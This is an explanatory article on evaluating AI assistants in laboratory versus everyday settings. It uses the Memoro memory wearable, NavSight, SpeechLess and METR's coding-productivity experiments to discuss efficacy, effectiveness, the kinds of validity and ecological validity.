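# Laboratory versus in-the-wild evaluation of AI assistants

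## Laboratory studies, field deployments and what each is meant to show

An AI assistant is a system built on AI models that helps a person with a task, such as remembering, finding the way or writing code. To find out whether an assistant helps its users, researchers evaluate it in two main settings: a laboratory, where the researcher decides what happens, and people's own surroundings, which specialists in human-computer interaction call "the wild". The same assistant can do well in one setting and badly in the other.

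Three examples illustrate the range of AI assistants. *Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) presents a wearable that helps people remember conversations. A headset picks up the speech around the wearer, and software stores it as text. A wearer who has forgotten part of a shopping list presses a button on a ring, asks "What was the third thing?" and hears a short answer through the headset, such as "Bananas". Wu, Zhang and colleagues developed NavSight (*NavSight in the Wild*, 2026), a phone app for people with low vision, who have lost part of their sight and still rely on the rest. It recognises 21 kinds of outdoor object in the camera picture, such as kerbs, poles and vehicles, and marks them on the screen with coloured outlines or overlays. Coding assistants are the most widespread of the three. Cursor, for example, is a program for writing software with a built-in language model that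 can search a project, edit its files and run commands.

### Four types of study

In a laboratory study, the researcher sets the place, tasks, time and conditions of use. In a field deployment, people use the assistant in their own surroundings and for their own purposes. A field experiment also takes place in everyday settings, but the researcher randomly assigns who has the assistant, when they have it, or which tasks they can use it for. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months.

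Suppose a company makes an earpiece that answers questions about earlier conversations. For a laboratory study, forty volunteers come to a room one at a time to hear an actor describe a family's summer plans. They then answer fifteen questions about the plans, some with the earpiece and some without. The researcher wrote the actor's script and can therefore mark every answer.

In a field deployment, twenty people take the earpiece home for three weeks. The software logs each question and the participants keep a diary. The researcher learns when people used the earpiece and what they asked, but not how those weeks would have gone without it. A field experiment provides that comparison. A hundred people keep the earpiece for eight weeks, a random draw decides in which weeks it works, and the researcher compares missed appointments in the weeks with and without it. If the researcher asks the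 owners the same questions every month for a year, the study is longitudinal. The term refers only to the timing of the measurements, so a deployment or a field experiment can also be longitudinal.

Research programmes often combine these types. For *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that can interpret a one-word question such as "bus?" using a record of what the user asked before in similar circumstances. They tested it with 18 people in three mock-up rooms and then with 13 people in everyday public places. In Wu and colleagues' field deployment of NavSight, 12 people used the app outdoors for a week and filled in daily surveys. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a field experiment on coding assistants, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and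 colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the programmer could use AI.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

An evaluation can test whether an AI assistant can help when people use it as intended, or whether it does help the people who have it in ordinary life. Medicine has long treated these as separate questions. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, defines efficacy as the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness as the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Haynes credits both terms to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. But according to Heather (2014), in *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, Cochrane called these concepts "effectiveness" and "efficiency" respectively,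 so readers of the older literature have to check which concept an author means by "effectiveness".

A drug can show efficacy but not effectiveness for reasons unrelated to its chemistry. Doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients or prescribe the drug wrongly, and Haynes reports that patients typically take less than half of what doctors prescribe. Similarly, an earpiece assistant that answered every question in the laboratory may go unused for a week in the field.

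Heather describes a finer scheme by Brian Flay, a smoking-prevention researcher, based on availability (whether people can get the treatment) and acceptance (whether they take it up and stick to it). An efficacy trial makes both as high as possible. A "treatment effectiveness" trial offers everyone the treatment and lets acceptance vary, while an "implementation effectiveness" trial lets both vary. For the earpiece, a session in which the researcher tells people when to use it tests efficacy. Giving it to people and letting them decide whether and when to use it tests treatment effectiveness. Asking fifty clinics to offer it to their patients tests implementation effectiveness, because some clinics will never offer it.

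The coding experiment is close to the middle of this scheme. Becker and colleagues paid for Cursor subscriptions and gave basic training, so availability was high, but programmers who were allowed to use AI on a task could choose not to. The experiment therefore measured the effect of allowing AI use, which may differ from the effect of using AI. An employer deciding on a policy would want to know the effect of allowing it.

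The distinction matters most when a study finds no benefit. If people took the earpiece home and remembered no more than before, the earpiece may be unable to help anyone, or it may be able to help but nobody wore it. Heather argues that an effectiveness trial alone cannot separate these explanations, but that an earlier efficacy trial can. Heather also adds a possibility missing from Flay's scheme, that participants never received the treatment in its intended form. This would happen if the earpiece kept losing its connection.

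Haynes also argues that a treatment which fails under ideal conditions will surely fail under usual ones, so it makes sense to test efficacy first. For assistants, this holds only if the laboratory offers ideal conditions, and an hour with an unfamiliar device often does not. SpeechLess depends on a history of earlier questions, which a newcomer does not have, so Kim and colleagues had to make up three fictional users and store 45 memories for each before the sessions began. Without those memories, the sessions would have tested the assistant at its worst, and a poor result would have been little evidence of its value to someone who had worn it for months.

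### Four kinds of validity

The usual terms for judging such studies come from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. They define validity as the approximate truth of an inference, so it is a property of conclusions rather than study designs. Researchers can draw both a sound and an unsound conclusion from the same data. Shadish, Cook and Campbell distinguish four kinds of validity, and research on coding assistants includes a failure of each.

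Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the assistant and the outcome vary together, and how strongly. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 15% less time to 9% more. Because that range includes both a speedup and a modest slowdown, the result does not establish that AI sped these programmers up or that it made no difference.

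Internal validity is how well a study shows that the assistant caused the observed difference. Random assignment is the main protection, but participants can undermine it by abandoning tasks after they are assigned. In the second METR experiment, some programmers were less likely to finish a task if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was, and the comparison would understate how much AI helped.

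Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. After the first METR experiment, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but the times they had logged for each task showed that AI had lengthened it by 19%. A study that relied on such estimates would have measured the programmers' impressions rather than their productivity. Counting output, such as lines of code, can also mislead, because AI can lead programmers to write longer code that does the same job, as Becker and colleagues point out.

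External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings, tasks, times and versions of the assistant. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a laboratory study at Google, found that 96 engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues warned against assuming that the figure would hold more broadly, for other tools or over time. The warning was apt, because the following year Becker and colleagues measured a 19% slowdown among experienced programmers working on large projects they knew well. The two studies differ in people, tasks and tools, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

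The slowdown did not last either. For the ten programmers who took part in both of its experiments, METR later estimated that work took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than its first experiment found. Any result about an assistant applies to a particular version, and these tools change so fast that the version is out of date within months.

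Researchers can test external validity by repeating an experiment in many places. The online textbook Bit by Bit, in *Validity*, gives an example from outside AI. A small study in California had found that households used less electricity when they learned how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. The company Opower and its research partners then tested this in 111 randomised experiments covering about 8.5 million households. The comparisons lowered consumption on average, but less at the sites that joined later, possibly because the utilities with the most environmentally minded customers had signed up first. Early buyers of an AI assistant may be similarly unrepresentative.

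Shadish and colleagues reject matching internal validity to the laboratory and external validity to the field, because a field experiment can identify a cause very well and a finding from the field may fail to hold elsewhere. A related term, "ecological validity", now usually means that a finding holds in everyday settings, though it originally meant something else.

### What "useful in daily life" has to mean

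As it stands, "useful in daily life" is too vague to measure. A workable definition has three parts: the person gets a better outcome than they would have had with their usual means, over a stated period, after subtracting the costs of use. In symbols, the net benefit is

B = Y₁ − Y₀ − C

where Y₁ is the outcome over the whole period with the assistant available, Y₀ is the outcome the same person would have had with their usual means, and C is what using the assistant cost them. Nobody can observe Y₀ directly for a person who had the assistant. It has to come from other people or from other weeks, and the case for field experiments rests on this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise asks that a claim name its population, comparison, outcome and study period.

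People's usual means of doing a task generally include some kind of aid. People who forget things write notes, set alarms and ask their spouses. Before designing SpeechLess, Kim and colleagues had people wear commercial smart glasses for a week, and some of them saw little use for the glasses when a phone could do the same task. A laboratory comparison between an assistant and unaided memory leaves out these other aids. The usual means can also change to include AI itself, and for a programmer who already works with AI every day, a comparison with no AI at all no longer measures what a new assistant would add.

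The study period has to be long enough for people to learn the assistant and to tire of it, and it has to include the days when nobody uses it. The drawbacks need the same attention as the benefits. Participants in the NavSight study could not fully rely on the app and had to divide their attention between the screen and the street, which is a serious drawback when the task is walking safely. Some drawbacks, such as the embarrassment of talking to one's glasses on a bus, are hard to measure in the same units as the benefit, and a researcher may do better to report them separately than to combine everything into one number.

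Small inconveniences can cancel a real benefit. Suppose the earpiece saves two minutes per question compared with searching through notes, and its owner asks three questions a week, saving six minutes. If charging the earpiece and repeating misheard questions take ten minutes a week, the owner loses four minutes overall, even though its laboratory result was valid.

### The trade-off between control and realism

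Researchers control conditions so that they can tell what caused a result, but the conditions they remove may determine whether the assistant is useful. Wu and colleagues note that researchers had tested visual navigation aids before NavSight indoors, in short sessions, with tasks such as walking down a corridor. Those tests would probably have missed the problems that NavSight's users met outdoors, where glare from the sun hid the app's markings, rain changed the look of the pavement and confused the recognition of walkable paths, and users risked being mistaken for people filming. However, a week of diaries from 12 people with no comparison group cannot show whether the app prevented any falls.

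In the SpeechLess laboratory sessions, Kim and colleagues reminded participants to speak aloud so that they could compare full spoken questions with shorter ones. During the earlier week with smart glasses, participants had avoided speaking aloud in places such as libraries and classrooms, even when they wanted help. The laboratory instruction therefore removed the obstacle that had prompted the design. The everyday deployment was also partly controlled, because Kim and colleagues ran the assistant on phones to avoid the stares that glasses attract. This isolated the effect of speaking less, but the deployment did not test how people would fare with the glasses.

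Random assignment has its own drawback, because some tasks must be done without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in METR's second experiment said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed much of the work that AI might have helped with most. One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand.

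## What a laboratory study can establish: the Memoro memory assistant

Memoro, a wearable assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations, is a good example because Zulfikar and colleagues published their scripts, questions and questionnaires along with the results. It ran on the language model text-davinci-003. OpenAI's list of withdrawn models, *Deprecations*, gives that model's shutdown date as 4 January 2024, four months before the paper appeared. The recommended replacement was itself due to shut down in September 2026. Nobody can now repeat the experiment with the same assistant, and its error rates are a poor guide to a current model's. However, the reasoning from the study's design to its conclusions does not depend on the model.

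### How the experiment worked

Memoro's software cuts the transcribed speech into blocks and stores each block with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the wearer asks for help, the software finds the ten blocks closest in meaning to the question and to the last 75 characters of conversation. The language model writes an answer from these blocks and then removes every word the wearer does not need, so "Her name is Sarah" becomes "Sarah".

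The wearer can ask for help in two ways. In Query Mode, the wearer asks a question aloud. In Queryless Mode, the wearer only presses the button, and the model predicts the question from the conversation. For example, a wearer who has named two of a friend's three favourite board games and then presses the button should hear the third.

Zulfikar and colleagues asked whether language models could make a memory assistant less disruptive during a conversation, which is a narrower question than whether it improves memory. Twenty people each went through four conditions in about an hour: no assistant, a baseline assistant, Query Mode and Queryless Mode. The baseline assistant searched the same store as the last two but needed complete questions and gave full-length answers.

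Each condition began with a recorded introduction of about two minutes, in which a fictional person described their life. Zulfikar and colleagues packed the scripts with detail to make it very hard to remember everything. One character, William Thompson, is a 42-year-old software engineer in Austin who has two children, created the apps BuzzPal and FoodMingle, and likes the novels of Ursula K. Le Guin. Participants then did some arithmetic to clear their short-term memory. In the conditions with an assistant, they also watched a video on how to use it and practised.

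After that they talked face to face with the researcher about the fictional person. The researcher worked six scripted questions into the conversation, such as what William's apps were called. Participants answered in their own words, decided when to consult the assistant, and filled in questionnaires afterwards.

### What control made possible

Because Zulfikar and colleagues had written the facts, they could check every answer the assistant gave. Two researchers who had not run the sessions, and did not know which condition an answer came from, classified the answers to 392 requests. Anyone with the scripts can repeat the check. In one Queryless Mode answer in the paper's appendix, the assistant described the windows of a character's house as blue, though they are black in her script. Probably no one would have noticed that mistake in a conversation about a real friend's house.

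The experiment also presented the fictional people in random order, so no condition had systematically easier facts, although with 20 participants some imbalance could remain. In ordinary life, people turn to an assistant when they are struggling. The conversations in which they use it are therefore harder than the others, and a simple comparison would make the assistant look worse than it is.

Comparing each participant's ratings across conditions also helped because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one participant rates their confidence at 20 without the assistant and 55 with it, while another gives 70 and 95. Their ratings differ widely, but both report a clear gain, which this comparison detects. If different people had tested each condition, the study would have needed many more participants. Zulfikar and colleagues also varied the order of the conditions between participants,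 known as counterbalancing, so that practice and tiredness would affect all conditions about equally. However, every participant still knew when the assistant was missing and may have rated that conversation with the others in mind.

### The results and what follows from them

The table gives the average results that Zulfikar and colleagues report.

| | No assistant | Baseline | Query Mode | Queryless Mode |
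|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recall (0–100) | 43 | 75 | 80 | 77 |
| Difficulty of recall (0–100) | 65 | 41 | 27 | 34 |
| Naturalness of the conversation (1–7) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Length of answer (characters) | – | 115 | 17 | 21 |
| Correct answers | – | 80% | 84% | 71% |
| Usability score (0–100) | – | 69 | 80 | 77 |

All three assistants raised confidence by more than 30 points, far more than chance would readily explain. Because the design was balanced, it is reasonable to conclude that having an assistant caused the increase. The baseline assistant, with its long answers, already brought confidence to 75, so most of the gain came from having a searchable store and little from Memoro's own innovations.

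The ratings also do not show that anyone remembered more, because participants with an assistant rated how well they could recall with its help, and self-ratings are weak evidence of recall anyway. The comparison was with unaided memory, whereas in *AR Secretary Agent* (2025), a test of memory glasses with 12 people, a third of the participants could take notes on their phones while listening to speeches. Everyone in that test then wrote down what they remembered.

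Some of the gain in confidence may come from expectation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them when no AI was involved. In the second of their two experiments, the 100 participants rated their own performance higher with the supposed AI, although they made no fewer errors. Newer evidence conflicts with this. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse described as AI-assisted. The students expected to do better with it, but afterwards they rated its usability and their workload no differently.

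An assistant that supplies the right name can obviously raise confidence without any placebo effect, but a comparison with no device cannot rule out that participants' expectations also raised it. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with a sham one, but a sham memory assistant would be hard to build because wearers would notice that its answers were useless. The comparison between Memoro and the baseline is less vulnerable to expectation effects because participants wore the headset and consulted an AI in both conditions.

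Participants may also have wanted to please the researcher, who sat opposite them during the conversation. *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports 450 interviews in Bangalore in which people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology they believed the interviewer had developed. The effect depends on the social relation between interviewer and participant, so the figure may not apply to volunteers at an American university.

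The cut in average answer length from 115 characters to 17 is the most secure result, because it is a measured property of the software and does not depend on anyone's opinion. The size of the cut does depend on the questions, however. Most of the scripted ones asked for names or short lists, which can be shortened to a word or two, whereas an explanation of why a colleague was upset would need more. Queryless Mode also saved time. Its answers began about 2.3 seconds after the button press, while asking the question and waiting for the answer in Query Mode took about 4.2 seconds in total.

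The evidence is weaker, and at best suggestive, on the study's main question of whether shorter answers made the assistant less disruptive. On a seven-point scale, agreement that operating the device interrupted the conversation averaged 5.6 for the baseline, 4.4 for Query Mode and 4.7 for Queryless Mode. Zulfikar and colleagues conclude that brevity reduced disruption, but no difference between any two assistants was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

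The accuracy figures of 84% and 71% leave out cases where the assistant correctly replied that the store held no answer. Counting those as successes gives 92% for the baseline, 90% for Query Mode and 71% for Queryless Mode, so Query Mode's apparent advantage over the baseline disappears. Queryless Mode did worse because the model often predicted the wrong question. One participant wanted Ursula's surname, but the model predicted a question about William's hobbies. Participants also chose what to ask, so the three percentages come from different requests rather than a common test.

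Half of the participants nevertheless ranked Queryless Mode first. Zulfikar and colleagues suggest that lower mental workload explains its popularity, since only Queryless Mode differed significantly in workload from having no assistant. But average workload was slightly lower in Query Mode, so the explanation is doubtful. Errors also had no real consequences for the participants. People might be less forgiving of the less accurate mode if an error could make them call a real acquaintance by the wrong name.

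**Naturalness.** Participants felt that they acted less naturally with any of the assistants, by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Attention, concentration, eye contact and feeling relaxed showed no significant differences, and the paper's abstract describes conversational quality as preserved. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest loss, and the results for concentration and eye contact came close to statistical significance. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a newer memory assistant, credits Memoro with raising confidence "without degrading conversation quality" but omits the loss of naturalness. All these ratings of conversation came from the wearer, and the other person was a researcher who knew about the device, so they don't show how a friend or a shop assistant would react. On average, participants did not quite agree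 that using Memoro during a conversation was polite.

### What the laboratory fixed in advance

The study's design made some of the conditions that decide whether a memory assistant is useful the same for every participant, including the need to remember. Each conversation contained six questions about facts the participant had heard minutes before, and participants asked Memoro for help about seven times per conversation. Outside the study, people may not need such help at all on some days. Because the number of requests reflects the script, it can't be used to estimate how often people need help in a day.

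The contents of the store were fixed too. It held only the introductions, about eight minutes of speech for all four characters, and the software added nothing during the conversations. Almost everything in it was a possible answer to somebody's question. Zulfikar and colleagues later had ten older people use a new version of Memoro in everyday life, and it recorded more than 140 hours of speech. A search through that much speech is more likely to return something similar but irrelevant.

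Finally, the assistant was always within reach. Instead of the ring button, participants pressed a key on a keyboard in front of them. They were already wearing the headset, had just practised with it, and knew that the researcher would not object. The study therefore could not measure uptake, the share of opportunities to use an assistant that people take.

These were sensible choices for comparing ways of asking for help, because a participant who never needs help provides no data. But they limit what we can learn from the questionnaire about daily life. Participants rated how useful Memoro would be in their everyday lives, giving Query Mode an average of 5.5 out of 7 and Queryless Mode 5.1. These ratings are predictions by people aged 18 to 32 who had used each mode for a few minutes. Zulfikar and colleagues write that "longitudinal and in-the-wild studies situated in natural settings"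 are needed to establish Memoro's usefulness in daily life, with both modes available at once and participants from more varied places.

### How generative models weaken laboratory control

A laboratory comparison also assumes that everyone in a condition tests the same thing. Generative models can violate this assumption because they usually choose each word partly by chance and can respond differently to the same input. Zulfikar and colleagues removed most of this randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how large a part chance plays, to zero. But participants still phrased their requests differently and so received answers of different quality.

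The effect on a small study can be large. Suppose each participant makes seven requests in Queryless Mode, and each request independently has a 71% chance of a correct answer. About one participant in eleven would then get seven correct answers, and about one in nine would get three or fewer, so participants would be rating the same assistant after seeing very different levels of accuracy.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) looked for problems of this kind in four of their own laboratory studies. Two were of voice assistants for cars, and two were of image generators for designers, one of which was only a paper mock-up. The paper describes five challenges and makes eighteen recommendations. Park and colleagues based these on reflection on their own work, and they call for studies that compare different ways of running such evaluations.

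It can be hard to work out why something went wrong. When a designer's sketch led to an irrelevant picture, the cause could be the drawing tool, the sketch or the image model. Park and colleagues recommend logging every prompt, output and delay, and labelling known failures. In one of the car studies, they separated the sessions with hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) from those without, to see which usability scores reflected the design. Zulfikar and colleagues logged and classified Memoro's answers, so a similar analysis should be possible.

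Standard usability questionnaires pose a related problem because their designers assumed that software behaves consistently. In the car studies, interviews suggested that low scores on the System Usability Scale often came from delays and hallucinations. Zulfikar and colleagues used the same scale, so Memoro's score of 80 reflects both the interface and text-davinci-003. Park and colleagues advise adding questions about trust and whether the result matched what the person intended, and asking people after each task what they had expected to happen.

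Users face the same uncertainty during the session. Drivers repeated commands because they could not tell whether the assistant had heard them, and some designers blamed their own "bad writing" for unexpected images. The recommended remedy is to show users how the system interpreted their input, for example with a live transcript. Memoro has no screen for a transcript, and in Queryless Mode the wearer hears only the answer, not the question the model predicted, so a wrong answer is hard to diagnose.

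Park and colleagues also found that people fell back on familiar habits. Designers who could sketch or annotate often typed text prompts instead, which limited what researchers could learn about the new tools. Park and colleagues argue that unpredictable output strengthens this tendency, although none of the four studies included a predictable system for comparison. They advise researchers to ask participants about prior experience, to give them time to experiment and practice tasks that resemble the real ones, and to introduce a system by what it can do rather than as "AI". The last suggestion might also lower the expectations that Kosch and colleagues observed.

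The remaining challenge is the old trade-off between realism and control, which variable output makes harder to manage. A paper mock-up behaves the same way for everyone but generates nothing, while a working model introduces delays and unexpected output. Park and colleagues recommend choosing between them according to the research question, restricting the model's instructions for tasks with a definite goal, and preparing substitute outputs in case the model fails. Such measures can alter what participants are testing. In one study the team switched between two image models to keep response times acceptable, so image quality depended partly on the model. They could account for this only because they had logged which model produced each image. Tighter restrictions make sessions easier to compare, but participants then use a more predictable assistant than they would at home.

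## Ecological validity and whether laboratory findings carry over

Researchers who doubt that a laboratory result applies to daily life often say the study lacks ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term in the 1940s, meant something quite different by it. His separate idea about how to design experiments is more helpful than the term for evaluating an assistant.

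### Brunswik's cues and situations

*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between an observable cue and the fact it indicates. For example, someone looking down a street at dusk may judge whether a shop is open by whether its lights are on. The correlation is near 1 in a town where shopkeepers switch off the lights when they close, and near 0 in one where shops stay lit all night. Ecological validity in this sense is a property of a cue in a particular environment, so the term does not apply to experiments.

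Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample situations as carefully as people, an approach he called "representative design". Psychologists try to choose participants who represent the population they want to describe, but they usually make up the tasks and situations themselves. Under Brunswik's approach, a researcher would first specify the conditions to which a finding should apply and then show how the experiment represents them. According to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond in *Representative Design* (1998), the underlying rule is that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances they have sampled.

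The Memoro experiment had twenty participants but only four fictional life stories. Adding another hundred participants would have made the averages more precise, but would not have made the conversations more typical.

To make a laboratory test representative, researchers could first message a hundred people at random moments during a week, ask each what they had last tried and failed to remember, and base the test questions on the replies. If two-thirds of the replies concerned where people had put their keys or glasses, a test about names and hobbies would greatly overstate the usefulness of an assistant that stores only speech.

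### How the term became vague

Hammond later traced the modern meaning of "ecological validity" to people confusing Brunswik's two ideas and using the term for something like representative design. Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology, helped popularise the new sense in the 1970s. He used it to warn that experimental situations may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, find that the modern term "ecological validity" mixes two ideas. Representativeness is how closely a study's materials and setting match everyday life, and generalisability is whether its results explain what happens there. A study can have either without the other. They consider generalisability more important, which leaves ecological validity so close to external validity that they question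 why psychologists needed a separate term.

Clinical neuropsychologists use a narrower, testable definition, under which a memory test has ecological validity if patients' scores predict how well they manage everyday tasks such as shopping or cooking. They distinguish this from verisimilitude, which is how closely a test's mental demands resemble those of everyday life. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of testing in schizophrenia, notes that verisimilitude rests on judgement rather than data. A researcher can therefore design a test that resembles shopping without learning whether its scores predict how well patients shop.

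Holleman and colleagues found that researchers apply "ecological validity" to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and theories, but seldom define it. They see two scales behind most uses, from artificial to natural and from simple to complex, with the laboratory at one end and the "real world" at the other. They argue that neither scale is well defined. For example, a blurred patch of stripes is simple to a vision scientist because one formula can describe it, but a participant may find it stranger than a photograph of zebras.

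The complaint about artificiality is much older than the term "ecological validity". In the 1890s Edward Thorndike timed how long hungry cats took to escape from a box, and the physiologist Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying a specific problem with them.

Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers always specify the setting they are studying. In their own field, which studies where people look when they are with others, they would replace "real-world attention" with attention while baking a cake together, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room. Similarly, researchers can test whether a memory assistant helps someone remember colleagues' names at a conference or what the doctor said, and it may do well at one and badly at the other.

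Research on AI still uses "ecological validity" loosely. In *HARP*, Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (2026) say that showing participants screenshots may reduce ecological validity, and they describe an experimental platform that lets participants talk to a live language model instead. The platform restores one feature of ordinary use, a model that responds to what the person types, but participants still work through a mock scenario that the researcher has chosen. Whether that matters depends on the claim a study makes, so calling the study "more ecologically valid" without stating that claim is too vague.

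### The argument against laboratory evidence

Without the term, the usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Daily use of an assistant differs from use in the laboratory.
2. These differences change the assistant's effect.
3. Therefore the laboratory effect does not show that the assistant is useful in daily life.

The argument depends on the second premise, because the first is undisputed and applies to every experiment, including those whose results hold everywhere.

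The second premise could mean that the differences do change the effect, which the critic has to show, or only that they may change it and nobody has shown otherwise. The weaker reading is enough for the conclusion as stated, because an effect that might not hold outside the laboratory does not establish that the assistant is useful there. But it gives no reason to think that the assistant is useless, and critics often go from saying that its usefulness is unproven to saying that it is useless.

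Thorndike's reply to Mills suggests that it is reasonable to ask critics to name a difference between the laboratory and real use and explain how it would alter the result. This is easy to do for Memoro, because the script guaranteed a need for help that may not arise in a real conversation. The colour of the laboratory walls also differs from that of most homes, but no one has a reason to think this matters.

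*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), an article about experiments on aggression, argues that whether results generalise depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, rather than on how lifelike the setting looks. A laboratory furnished as a living room may still feel like an examination. Participants who believe they are being tested may consult an assistant to get the answer right, whereas at dinner with friends they would say "I forget".

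### The dispute over everyday memory

Memory researchers argued over the second premise for about twenty years. In 1978 Neisser opened a conference on practical aspects of memory by attacking a century of laboratory work. Kvavilashvili and Ellis sort his criticism into three charges. The first was that the experiments had established little that a kindergarten child did not already know, such as that people remember meaningful material better than meaningless material. The second was that psychologists had neglected the questions that interest everyone else, such as why people forget appointments. The third was that their settings and materials, such as lists of unrelated words, were so unlike everyday life that the results probably would not apply to it.

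Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, replied with a parable about early chemists who refuse to use test tubes and study only rising dough and rusting armour. They distinguished the realism of a study's methods from the generality of its conclusions. Ideally a study has both, but if researchers must choose, Banaji and Crowder preferred artificial methods that yield general conclusions. They also held that the more complex a phenomenon is, the more it needs to be studied under controlled conditions.

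Banaji and Crowder's examples of realistic but uninformative work include a study of whether stereotypes about drivers affect memories of traffic accidents. The researcher interviewed people who had been in an accident or seen one, and asked about their stereotypes only afterwards, when the accident could already have changed them. No one knew what each person had seen. Only 13 of 500 cases allowed a comparison of drivers' and witnesses' memories of the same accident. They add that everyday situations differ so much that a finding from one may not apply to another.

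For the opposite case, they describe an experiment by Thomas Landauer and Robert Bjork, in which people memorised made-up first and last names on a screen. Participants remembered the names better when the gaps between repetitions grew longer. The task was hardly lifelike, but anyone can use the method to learn names. Kvavilashvili and Ellis give a similar example. In 1897 Adolf Jost found that people recalled about three times as many nonsense syllables after 24 repetitions over twelve days as after 24 repetitions over three days. Eight decades later, post office workers learning to type postcodes also did better with spread-out practice.

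Douglas Mook had defended artificial experiments on different grounds in 1983, arguing that many of them are not meant to predict everyday behaviour. Some test a theory's predictions about what should happen in the laboratory, and others show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Mook's example was Harry Harlow's finding that infant monkeys preferred a warm cylinder covered in terry cloth to a wire figure with a rubber nipple. Harlow concluded that hunger alone cannot explain infants' attachment to their mothers. He was not predicting what monkeys would choose in the jungle, so it does not matter that no wild monkey ever meets a wire mother.

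Mook's defence applies to some findings about assistants. Memoro's participants were, on average, no less confident with its very short answers than with the baseline assistant's long ones. That result counts against the general idea that people need a full sentence before they trust an answer, even if the conversations were not typical. But the defence does not apply to the claim that an assistant is useful in daily life, because that claim is a prediction about daily life.

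Banaji and Crowder's defence does not cover the claim either. A principle such as the benefit of spaced practice may hold wherever people memorise things, but the benefit of an assistant also depends on facts about the setting, such as how often people forget something that matters, whether they have a notebook, and whether they are willing to talk to a headset around other people. Principles of memory do not supply these facts, so Neisser's worry is the relevant one for questions of usefulness.

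Banaji and Crowder's criticism of uncontrolled studies still holds. If owners of a memory assistant report fewer forgotten appointments after a month, they may have become more careful because they were in a study. The remedy is controlled comparisons in everyday settings, and Neisser would not have objected. According to Kvavilashvili and Ellis, he never proposed giving up laboratory methods, and by 1988 he was praising the "renewed vigor and creativity" of laboratory research. They think Banaji and Crowder were attacking a position that no one held by then.

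### Paired results from the laboratory and the field

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared average laboratory and field effects on 38 topics, including aggression, leadership and memory. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.73, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that the laboratory had generally produced "psychological truths, rather than trivialities".

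Gregory Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each pair matched the average effect in laboratory studies of a topic with the average effect in studies of the same topic in the field or under more realistic conditions. The overall correlation was 0.71 after Mitchell removed one outlier, but it varied greatly between branches of psychology.

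| Branch of psychology | Pairs | Correlation of laboratory and field effects | Effects that changed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and organisational (people at work) | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 |
| All branches | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 |

The overall correlation falls to 0.55 when the research on people at work is excluded. This is partly because social psychologists more often study small effects. Fradera (2012) points out in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* that small effects change direction more easily than large ones. In Mitchell's data, about 23% of small laboratory effects changed direction in the field, compared with under 3% of large ones. Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, quotes Mitchell's warning that a surprising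 number of laboratory findings may be "affirmatively misleading" about what happens elsewhere.

A correlation of 0.71 mainly reflects whether topics with large laboratory effects also have large field effects, so it offers limited reassurance that the effects are similar in size. If every field effect were half as large as its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1.

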